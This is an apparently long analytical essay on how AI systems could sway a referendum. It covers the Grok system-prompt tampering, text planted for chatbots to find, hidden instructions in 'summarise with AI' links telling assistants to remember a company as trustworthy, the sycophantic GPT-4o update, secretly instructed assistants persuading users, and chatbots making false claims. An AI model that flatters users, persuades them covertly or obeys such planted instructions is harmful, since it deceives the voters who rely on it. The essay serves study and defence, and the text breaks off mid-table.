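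These reports are a biased sample. A company sees only the operators who use its models, and the September campaigns ran on downloaded models that no company could switch off. An operation that nobody detected would not appear in any report. Claims of success also call for caution, because people tend to exaggerate when they report to their bosses. Huo (2026) notes in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* that the Russian operators used ChatGPT largely to write such progress reports. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that AI can raise the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

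Simulations can't close that gap either. *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded how far the simulated population's beliefs moved. The simulated campaigns are useful as example attacks for testing detectors. But the researcher configures how the simulated beliefs respond, so the results are not evidence of how far a real village's beliefs would move.

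### One assistant with millions of users

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began to answer questions on unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers. xAI said the next day that somebody had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised to publish its system prompts, review any changes to them beforehand and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

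One edit to Grok changed the answers given to a huge number of people within hours, without fake accounts or any need to persuade editors. People noticed because the remarks were so out of place. If the edit had affected only questions about South Africa, or only questions about a local tax, each user would have seen one slightly odd answer to a relevant question and had nothing to compare it with. There is no evidence that the episode changed anybody's vote, and it was hopeless as an attempt at persuasion, but it shows that one person with the right access can change a popular assistant's political answers.

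An employee acting alone or an intruder with a stolen password could edit a chatbot's system prompt, and access controls help against both. They don't help against the owner, who is entitled to edit the prompt. Owners can restrict what their chatbots say. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, runs its own official chatbot, which refuses to discuss the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989, in line with Chinese censorship rules. Publishing system prompts lets outsiders check them for slant. Slant that comes from post-training doesn't appear in any prompt, so outsiders can find it only by asking many questions and comparing the answers.

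An assistant can also give voters wrong information by accident. NPR reported in November 2026 on a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of their answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date. The rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic replied that part of the test had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

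Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a broader test, in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that 90% of the election answers failed in some way, but that figure includes bias and poor choice of sources, which are harder to judge than factual errors.

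Wrong information about voting procedure can stop people from voting without changing their opinions. American election rules differ between states, counties and even precincts, and States United's *AI and Elections* warns that an answer for the wrong state or year can lead a voter to miss a deadline or go to the wrong polling place. Suppose 200,000 of a million voters ask an assistant how to vote, 14% get a wrong answer, and one in twenty of those loses their vote because of it, for a total of 1,400 lost votes. If the two sides use the assistant equally, the losses nearly cancel out. If 60% of its users support the tax, the Yes side loses 280 more votes than the No side, without anyone intending it. These inputs are invented except for the 14%, which comes from questions that testers chose rather than from what voters usually ask.

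Voters also ask chatbots whom to vote for. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that David Rand, a Cornell professor who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a campaign forum for a school board election and asked which candidates best matched his values. Friends who knew more about local politics agreed with the reasoning behind his picks. Few voters would watch the whole forum, so this is a real benefit, but Rand warned that AI tends to mirror its users' biases.

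### The text that models learn from

People without inside access to a chatbot's developer can still publish text for its models to find. The text can reach a model slowly, when the developer collects web pages to train the next one, or quickly, when a chatbot searches the web to answer a question. Planted text in a search result does no further harm once the search tool drops the page, but text that a model has learned from may influence its answers until the developer retrains or replaces the model.

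The pro-Kremlin Pravda network seems to be built to get invented stories into AI models' training data, since its sites are hard for people to use and get few visitors. This doesn't show that it works, and Schroeder and colleagues state rather too confidently that models absorb such stories the next time they are trained.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025 and found that they repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports much lower figures from a test of four chatbots. About 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to a Pravda site, usually with a warning that the source was disputed. The paper argues that chatbots fall back on these sites mainly in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published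 little. An audit of obscure claims will therefore find far more repetition than an audit of well-covered ones, which probably explains much of the difference between the two results.

The dispute affects which defence to choose. If the network's volume changes what models learn, developers need to filter its pages out of their training text. If the network only fills gaps in coverage, newspapers and public bodies can do a lot by publishing accurate pages on neglected subjects. Even then, a local referendum could be vulnerable, because there may be few honest pages about it. A hundred planted pages would be 1% of the material on a subject with 9,900 honest pages, but 83% of the material on a village tax with only twenty.

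In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed how easily someone can fill such a gap. He published a page on a personal website that ranked him as a champion hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the claim. No such contest existed, so nobody had written anything to contradict it.

Companies now compete to influence what chatbots say about them. Much of this is ordinary marketing, such as writing clear pages about a product, but some of it is covert. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported that 31 companies had hidden instructions in links that offered to summarise a page with AI. The instructions told the user's assistant to remember the company as a trustworthy source, which could tilt its later recommendations. The attempts Microsoft found came from businesses, not political campaigns. But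 political parties have the same motive, and a voter who clicked such a link might get slanted answers for months without knowing why.

Planted text can also be combined with the false fronts that OpenAI found. A fake institute could publish a report, small news sites could reprint it, and a chatbot searching the web could then find several seemingly separate outlets reporting the same thing. The October 2026 operations got as far as the reprinting. The chatbot step is a projection, but a modest one, because chatbots already cite small news sites.

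### Influence that nobody planned

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT for about 500 million people a week. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they proposed, including plainly bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. The company said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and the new reward weakened another that had limited flattery. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model seemed slightly off, but no test before the release specifically measured flattery.

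Unlike a slanted assistant, a flattering one doesn't push all voters in a referendum in the same direction, because it tells Yes voters that they are wise to vote Yes and No voters that they are wise to vote No. But it leaves both groups' mistakes uncorrected. A voter who wrongly believes that the tax will cost £1,400 a year, when the real figure is £140, comes away more confident. This hardly changes the result if such mistakes are equally common on both sides. If a campaign has already spread the false figure, however, the assistant helps that campaign by failing to correct it.

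Anthropic has measured how often its own assistant might weaken a user's judgement. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used AI to classify about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential", each of which they graded from mild to severe:

- **Reality distortion**, in which a person's beliefs become less accurate, for instance because the assistant confirms a baseless theory. The potential was severe in about 1 conversation in 1,300.
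- **Value judgement distortion**, in which a person adopts the assistant's view of what is right or important in place of their own. This was severe in about 1 in 2,100.
- **Action distortion**, in which a person acts against their own values, for instance by sending a message that the assistant wrote and later regretting it. This was severe in about 1 in 6,000.

Mild forms were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. Users also tended to rate conversations with moderate or severe potential more highly than others. Training on user approval, which went wrong in the flattering update, will therefore reward some of the conversations that most weaken people's judgement.

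The rates are low, but assistants hold many conversations. If a million voters each have ten conversations in the weeks before the referendum, a rate of 1 in 1,300 means about 7,700 conversations with a severe potential for reality distortion. Hardly any of these would be about the tax, since the risk was highest in personal matters such as relationships and health. Sharma and colleagues also measured the potential for harm from transcripts, and could rarely confirm what happened to the person afterwards. Their study is therefore better evidence that assistants sometimes take over people's judgement than that this happens in politics.

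The routes call for different defenders, because only some of them involve an intruder whom somebody could shut out.

| Route | Who could use it | What it depends on | Documented | Still projection | Is there an intruder to shut out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of fake accounts | Governments, parties, private firms | Accounts that survive platform checks; ranking by engagement | Crude campaigns run by agents | Large adaptive swarms; a changed result | Yes, the platform can remove the accounts |
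| False fronts, such as invented journalists | Mainly governments so far | Editors and staff who don't know who is behind them | Reprinted articles; false claims that drew official denials | A changed result | Partly: an AI company can ban the operators, but they can use downloaded models |
| Tampering with an assistant | A rogue employee or a hacker | Access to the system prompt or training | Grok, May 2025 | A subtle slant before a vote | Yes, through access controls and review |
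| Slant chosen by the assistant's owner | The developer or operator | Users who trust it and can't compare answers | Political censorship in DeepSeek's chatbot | A deliberate push in a close referendum | No, the owner is entitled to make the change |
| Planted text | Governments, companies, anyone with a website | Subjects with few reliable pages | Chatbots that repeat planted claims, though how often is disputed | Lasting changes to what models have learned | Partly: developers can filter known sites, but new ones keep appearing |
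| Accidental wrong answers | Nobody | Voters who rely on one source | Wrong answers about voting in 2026 | The number of votes lost | No |
| Flattery and lost judgement | Nobody | Training that rewards approval | The update of April 2025; Anthropic's rates | An effect on political decisions | No |

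## Measuring how far AI moves people's views

A slanted assistant can reach half the voters in a referendum without changing the result if its answers don't change anyone's mind. To measure how far chatbots change minds, researchers have had tens of thousands of people argue about politics with them. They find large effects when they pay people to argue with a chatbot, and a very small one when people use a chatbot for whatever they like.

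### How an experiment measures persuasion

Suppose researchers ask 1,000 people about a tax, have a chatbot argue against it, and then ask again. Support could fall because of the chatbot, that week's news, or the first question, which made people think. So the researchers pick half the people at random to have a control conversation instead, on a neutral subject such as autumn. Random choice makes the two groups alike on average, and the news and the first question affect both. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would produce, the arguments caused the difference.

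Studies report this difference in units that are easy to confuse. In many, people rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If the average is 50 after the control conversation and 40 after the arguments, the effect is 10 percentage points. This could happen without anyone changing sides, if some people moved from 90 to 80 and others from 30 to 20. Other studies count the share of people on each side, so a 10-point effect means that a net tenth of them switched.

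To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD) of people's opinions. If opinions about the tax have an SD of 30 points, a shift of 10 points is 0.33 SD. When opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.36 SD moves someone from the middle of the population past about 14% of the others, and a shift of 0.034 SD moves them past about 1%.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

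Kobi Hackenburg, of the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models), led three of the main studies. The largest, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), used 76,977 responses from UK adults. Participants discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. Typical effects were around 10 points on a 0–100 scale. Conversation was more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, by 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for GPT-4.5. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

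The study tested several things that might make a model more persuasive. Increasing a model's size, with ten times as much computing power used in training, added about 1.6 points. Post-training could make a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI released seven months apart, apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points. Personalisation, which many people have feared since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.4 points, even when the researchers trained models on participants' age, politics and stated reasons.

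The researchers also built a program much like the optimiser that picks messages only for their effect. They trained a second model to predict how far each reply would shift a person's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least twelve replies and sent the one predicted to shift it most. This added 2.3 points to the 7.3 that freely downloadable models achieved without it. It made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as the earlier GPT-4o. It added only 0.6 points for the most advanced commercial models.

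Of eight persuasion strategies, giving facts and evidence worked best. It moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that instruction. On average, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

Many of those claims were false. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt moved people by an estimated 15.9 points, and 30% of its claims were inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

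Whether facts make a chatbot more persuasive may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave their chatbots the same instruction to use information. The instruction made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive and GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, and it did not increase persuasion overall. An auditor who looks only for fact-heavy answers could therefore miss a persuasive chatbot.

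### Campaign advertisements and real candidates

Chen, Kalla and Le also compared chatbots with the videos campaigns already use. Some of their American participants watched a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds in favour of letting illegal immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot. The video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3. On the minimum wage the gap was wider, at 5.9 points against 13.6, but the video figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study. The chatbots took more of people's time than the videos did, and wrote about 600 words in a typical conversation. These numbers look larger than Hackenburg's partly because they count people who changed sides.

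People have firmer views about famous candidates than about college fees. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change views of candidates among voters in the 2024 American election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. A short conversation with an AI that supported one of the leading candidates changed preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. The effect shrank when the AI had to avoid factual claims, as the security researcher Olejnik notes. *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, a commentary on the research, notes that the AI persuaded only people who already opposed the candidate, did better on policies than on personality, and had its smallest effect in the polarised United States. Views on a local tax are probably easier to change than views on a presidential candidate, since few voters have a settled opinion about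 the tax or a party label to guide them.

### AI against champion debaters

The same commentary, written without evidence from a direct contest between AI and skilled people, judged AI a very good persuader but probably not a superhuman one. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran such a contest in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with 18,978 conversations. Participants typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

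| Persuader | Average shift on the 0–100 scale |
|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 12.9 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. It narrowed the gap but didn't close it. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI average. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to people, depending on the group.

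The AI seems to have been more persuasive mostly because it said more. A debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

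This doesn't quite prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because the restriction changed length, speed and claims all at once. A fast stream of text may also leave people less time to think of objections. People may also object less when they think they are talking to a machine. In experiments reported in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), an AI wrote every reply, and participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more than those who believed it was a person. They saw little point in trying to persuade a machine. The topics were mild, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, so people may defend their political views harder. Still, disclosing that it is an AI may not make a chatbot any less persuasive.

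In the debater experiments, false claims were associated with about as much persuasion as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. Their new opinions therefore depended little on whether the claims were true. If an opinion is a person's own only when it would have been different had the facts been different, many of these opinions were not the participants' own.

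Most of the effect also disappeared within a year. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Harari warned about somebody who could manipulate people "reliably", and the best evidence so far falls well short of that. About half the opponents kept their view even immediately after a long conversation with a skilled AI. But the effect doesn't need to last if a campaign holds the conversation the night before a vote.

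### Getting people to act

Changing a rating on an opinion scale takes little effort. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to another website and give their name and email address. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the next.

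Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the AI's effect on opinions had almost no correlation (0.05) with its effect on petition signing. With so few combinations, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. But the ranking of strategies also differed between the two outcomes. Giving facts about the issue was among the best methods for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures, where a mixture of techniques did best. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the petition, and it got signatures mainly from people who already did.

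An experiment that measures only opinions can miss this second kind of influence. Suppose 100,000 opponents of the tax don't plan to vote, and a chatbot persuades 5% of them to go. The No side gains 5,000 votes, although nobody has changed their mind about the tax. The 5% is invented, and going to a polling station takes more effort than filling in a form. The debater study gives some further evidence, from small donations. Participants could give away part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised the average gift to Save the Children by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, when participants received another £1, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave.

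### Eight weeks with a chatbot that has an agenda

All of these experiments began by putting a person in front of a chatbot that wanted to argue. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled. After four weeks of ordinary use, the researchers assigned 3,160 of them at random to three groups:

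- 1,422 people got an assistant with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone.
- 1,106 people, the control group, kept the ordinary assistant.
- 632 people also kept the ordinary assistant, but at the end had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The assistant was secretly instructed to mention basic income in passing when a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation, and to add a sentence or two for or against it. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and only if a natural opening came up. A company might try similar stealth persuasion if it wanted to influence its users without being caught.

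The assistant had few openings to raise basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered the topic in a conversation. The researchers then created more openings by giving all three groups a daily economics story and suggested questions about money. Even so, the assistant raised basic income in only about 3.4% of the stealth group's conversations over the eight weeks, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic.

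Eight weeks of this shifted opinions by 0.034 SD, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from almost exactly zero to 0.069. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 SD, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues note that the stealth effect is similar in size to a campaign advertisement's effect on how much people like a candidate.

The 0.034 is an average over everyone in the stealth group, including those whom the assistant never argued with. To estimate the effect on people it did reach, the researchers divided by the increase in reach that the secret instructions caused. Being in the stealth group raised a person's chance of having at least one conversation in which the assistant argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (The 60% who encountered basic income is a higher figure because it counts any mention.) So the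 effect on those reached is

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067,

or 0.068 when calculated from the unrounded figures. The division assumes that the instructions had no effect on people with whom the assistant never argued.

Even among the people it reached, the stealth assistant had less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The weakness of its message therefore reduced the average effect more than its failure to reach half the users, which halved it. A typical stealth conversation contained 54 words in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The two models behind the assistant had larger effects in a separate test where people had to discuss basic income, shifting opinions by 0.56 and 0.82 SD.

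Forgetting may also explain part of the difference. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect within minutes, whereas a stealth message could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before that survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD. These people were not randomly selected, so this is only weak evidence. Repetition didn't seem to increase the effect. The third of users expected to have the most openings, based on their earlier conversations, had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the third expected to have the fewest, but their views moved no further.

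Some users noticed the attempt to persuade them. On a five-point scale, the stealth group's ratings of how much the assistant tried to persuade them were 0.13 points higher than the control group's, and their ratings of its bias were 0.12 points higher. They were also slightly less willing to recommend the assistant or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that would discourage a company from trying stealth persuasion. However, the cost looks small, because the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and didn't use it detectably less. A company might accept that cost if its users had no better alternative.

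The experiment tested one issue, with a restrained prompt and no post-training for persuasion, which a determined company could add. Participants had used the assistant for only four weeks before it began to argue, and they knew the study might show them persuasive material. For these reasons, the real danger could be larger than 0.034 SD. It could also be smaller, because the researchers picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, and added features to create openings for persuasion. They expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a major election.

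### From an effect to a number of votes

Velez and colleagues also treated support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a vote. On that measure, stealth persuasion moved 1% of people to the other side, and the open conversation moved 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth result runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so stealth persuasion may have won no votes.

An assistant's effect on a referendum depends on how many people use it, how often it gets a chance to persuade them, and how often that changes their vote. Suppose a million people vote on the tax, and 500,000 of them use the same assistant, whose owner wants a No. If half of those users favour the tax, 250,000 people could switch to No. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion would reach 51% of them (127,500) and change about 2% of those votes, or roughly 2,500.

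The owner could instead wait for users to bring up politics and then argue openly. Velez and colleagues quote figures that Anthropic published in October 2026 on 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. About 0.51% were about elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. People in the stealth group had about 65 conversations each over the eight weeks. At these rates, the 250,000 targets would have about 16 million conversations, including 83,000 about elections or voting and 1,600 in which the user asked for a recommendation.

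| What the assistant does | Targets it argues with | Share who switch | Votes moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips arguments into other conversations | 127,500 | 2% | 2,500 |
| Argues in every conversation about elections or voting | At most 83,000 | 21% | 17,400 |
| Does so only when the subject is the tax, in one such conversation out of five | At most 16,600 | 21% | 3,500 |
| Argues only when someone asks how to vote | At most 1,600 | 21% | 340 |

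The estimates for the open strategies are probably too high. They assume each conversation is with a different voter, but a few keen people may account for many of the conversations, and such people are usually the hardest to persuade. The estimates also leave out forgetting. If the conversations happened on average a month before the vote and 40% of the effect survived, the 17,400 would fall to about 7,000. The number of conversations is also on the high side because the researchers paid for them. Claude's users may also talk about politics more or less than other people do.

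No row of the table reaches the roughly 20,000 switched votes needed to decide a result of 520,000 to 480,000. But each switched vote takes one from Yes and gives it to No, so the 2,500 switched by stealth persuasion would change the margin by 5,000. That could have decided a referendum that the tax lost by less than half a percentage point. At the top of the confidence interval, stealth persuasion would have switched 9,250 votes, enough to decide a result within about 1.8 points. At the bottom, it would have lost the owner 4,000 votes.

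An owner who didn't mind being noticed could move more votes. At Anthropic's rate, each target would have between three and four conversations about politics or social issues in eight weeks. If the assistant argued against the tax at length in one of these conversations with each target, and 21% switched, it would move 52,500 votes. But this would take 250,000 conversations, and any of those users could publish theirs.

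### Whether real-world influence will grow

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that getting people's attention will remain the obstacle, and that persuading someone who is already listening is the easy part. The article cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 for each voter persuaded, against $100 for traditional campaigning. AI is not much cheaper because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a news feature in *Science*, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk about politics with an AI.

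Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted in 2023 that AI would become superhuman at persuasion before it did so at general intelligence. Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked outside experiments, somebody should have seen it, because every campaign and intelligence agency in the world can get an AI that beats champion debaters. Tadepalli's explanation for the lack of visible results is that AI can't make anyone listen to it, even though it can win a debate.

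This is good evidence against large effects but only weak evidence against small ones. If an assistant moved 2,500 votes in a million, support for the tax would fall by a quarter of a percentage point. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three points, so pollsters would not detect the change.

In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, accepts much of the sceptics' case about the present. Linch gives more weight to the modest effects seen so far in the world than to the experiments, and places AI's overall ability between an average person's and an average professional's. But Linch also suspects that experiments understate what the models can do, because researchers have to behave ethically. Researchers from Zurich acted unethically when they secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people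 post opinions and invite others to change them. The accounts invented identities, including a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, and changed minds more often than about 98% of human users. The same model had reached only about the 78th percentile in OpenAI's own test, which had people rate written arguments of the same kind. Still, everyone who posts on the Reddit forum has asked for an argument, so the AI accounts already had the attention that Simon thinks is scarce.

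In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) argued that AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders in the near future. Others expect AI's influence to grow even if it doesn't become much more skilled at persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* observes that the people who influence us most, such as friends and partners, do so through long hours of personal contact. AI companions can spend that much time with people, while campaigns can't. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical AI that mediates much of what people read. Such an AI might convince a leader that a trusted adviser was a traitor, though not of an obvious falsehood such as one plus one being three.

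The two camps largely agree about the experiments but disagree about whether people will use AI more in their political lives. Anthropic's figures can help track this. If conversations about elections rose from 0.51% of the total to 5%, each of the 250,000 targets would have about three in eight weeks, and lack of attention would no longer protect the referendum. Simon's other worry depends less on reach. Simon's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* argues that the greater danger is a slow loss of trust in institutions, which could happen even if nobody changed their vote.

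### What the experiments leave out

The field experiment lasted eight weeks, but many people will use an assistant for decades. Velez and colleagues saw no clear sign that the effect grew from week to week, which counts against the idea that small nudges add up. They cancelled a survey planned for four weeks after the experiment because the initial effect was so small, so they don't know how long it lasted. A ten-year trial would need a control group that agreed to avoid assistants for ten years, and such people would soon be unusual.

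The studies measured agreement with particular statements, preferences between candidates, or single acts such as signing. None tested for an induced preference shift, which is a change in what people want caused by the system meant to serve those wants. An assistant that never mentioned the tax might, over several years, teach Nora to care more about her bills and less about the school. She would then vote No in the referendum for reasons she had held for some time. Surveys before and after a conversation about the tax would show no effect. Experiments with biased writing assistants come closer to testing this, but they are also short.

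These experiments also did not expose people to many AI systems at once. Experiments on groups of agents have done so only briefly and with few people.

Influence that spreads from person to person also makes the usual method less reliable, because people in the two groups may live in the same town. Suppose an assistant lowers support for the tax by two points among its users, and users' conversations with neighbours lower it by one point among everyone else. A comparison of users with non-users finds an effect of one point, although support has fallen by at least that much everywhere. Researchers could avoid the problem by randomly assigning whole towns to different versions of the assistant. They would need the company's cooperation, and in the weeks before a real vote the experiment would itself be an attempt to sway the result.

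## Limiting manipulation inside the AI models

A single change to a popular assistant reaches everyone who uses it, whether it slants the answers or corrects them. Developers are therefore well placed to deal with problems that involve no intruder, such as accidental errors and flattery. They can also limit what operators get a model to do. They have tried making models accurate, penalising models for changing what people want, and publishing rules that outsiders can check.

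### Telling the model to be accurate

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans, one of which tested an accuracy rule. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. Researchers then told a chatbot to argue for or against the theory. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot.

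The table covers the chatbots that had instructions to argue for the theory.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | Claims that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 97% | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 97% | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 85% | +4.6 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 | 88.6% |
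| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 | 82.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 | 3.6% |

The first two versions of GPT-4o lowered belief by 12 to 13 points when they argued against a theory, so they spread false beliefs about as effectively as they corrected them. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no detectable difference. Telling the model to use only accurate arguments cut the harmful effect by about two thirds and left the corrections about as strong.

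The instruction worked partly because the model sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. In about 15% of conversations it didn't argue for the theory, often because the facts it began to list contradicted the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, its effect was 64% as large as without the instruction.

An operator who wants to mislead people will leave an accuracy instruction out of the system prompt, so the result for GPT-5.2 is more encouraging. The researchers explicitly allowed the four newer models to invent evidence, but GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. This suggests that a developer can build in resistance that an operator can't simply delete, though the experiment doesn't show which part of the model's training was responsible. An AI system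 did the fact-checking, and it may have missed errors that it shares with the chatbots.

Other results from the study suggest that the damage is limited. After the first experiment, participants learned that the chatbot had misled them and had a second conversation that corrected its false claims. Their belief fell to about six points below its starting level. Voters who hear a false claim the night before a referendum would get no such correction. In the last experiment, participants also wrote mock social media posts about their theory. Arguments against the theory reduced the share willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. Arguments for it raised that share by at most nine points, which could be due to chance. False beliefs from a chatbot may therefore spread less from person to person than corrections do.

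### True statements that mislead

Even with the accuracy instruction, the chatbot increased belief in the theories. Costello and colleagues also found that belief rose by 11.5 points in the quarter of standard GPT-4o's conversations with the most accurate claims, almost as much as in its conversations overall. They call this paltering, using true statements to give a false impression. A fact-checker who examines such claims one at a time will find little wrong with them.

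Paltering is likely to be a bigger problem in a referendum than in the study. The study's fact-checking software rated 91% of the participants' theories as false, so accurate facts usually counted against them. In a debate about a tax, both sides have true things to say, so Nora's slanted assistant could pass every fact check.

A developer could look for this kind of selection across many answers. Suppose there are twelve relevant facts about the tax, six for it and six against, and an assistant picks four at random for each user. All four will count against the tax in about 3% of answers, so one such answer doesn't prove that the selection is biased. If half of a thousand answers look like this, the selection is not random. But the calculation assumes that the twelve facts are equally relevant, and the two campaigns would probably disagree about that.

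### Penalising changes in what people want

An accuracy rule also does nothing about induced preference shifts, in which an assistant gradually changes what Nora cares about. To discourage them, developers can change what they reward in training:

score = reward − λ × distance between the preferences people end up with and their baseline preferences

The reward might be users' satisfaction. The baseline is the set of preferences users would have had under some standard of comparison, and λ is the penalty the developer applies for each unit of distance from it.

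*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) tested such a penalty on simulated users. Without it, a recommender system scored 7.49 for user satisfaction when judged by the preferences its users ended up with, −0.08 by the preferences they started with, and −1.09 by the preferences they would have had if the recommendations had been random. The penalty lowered the first score to 5.28 but raised the other two to 6.21 and 4.57.

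However, the result depends on the baseline. Suppose Nora gives the school a weight of 60 out of 100 compared with her bills. Prices are rising, and without an assistant she would lower that weight to 40 by the end of the year. Assistant A often mentions what the school does for the village, while assistant B mostly talks about prices. The developer sets λ at 0.5.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
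|---|---|---|
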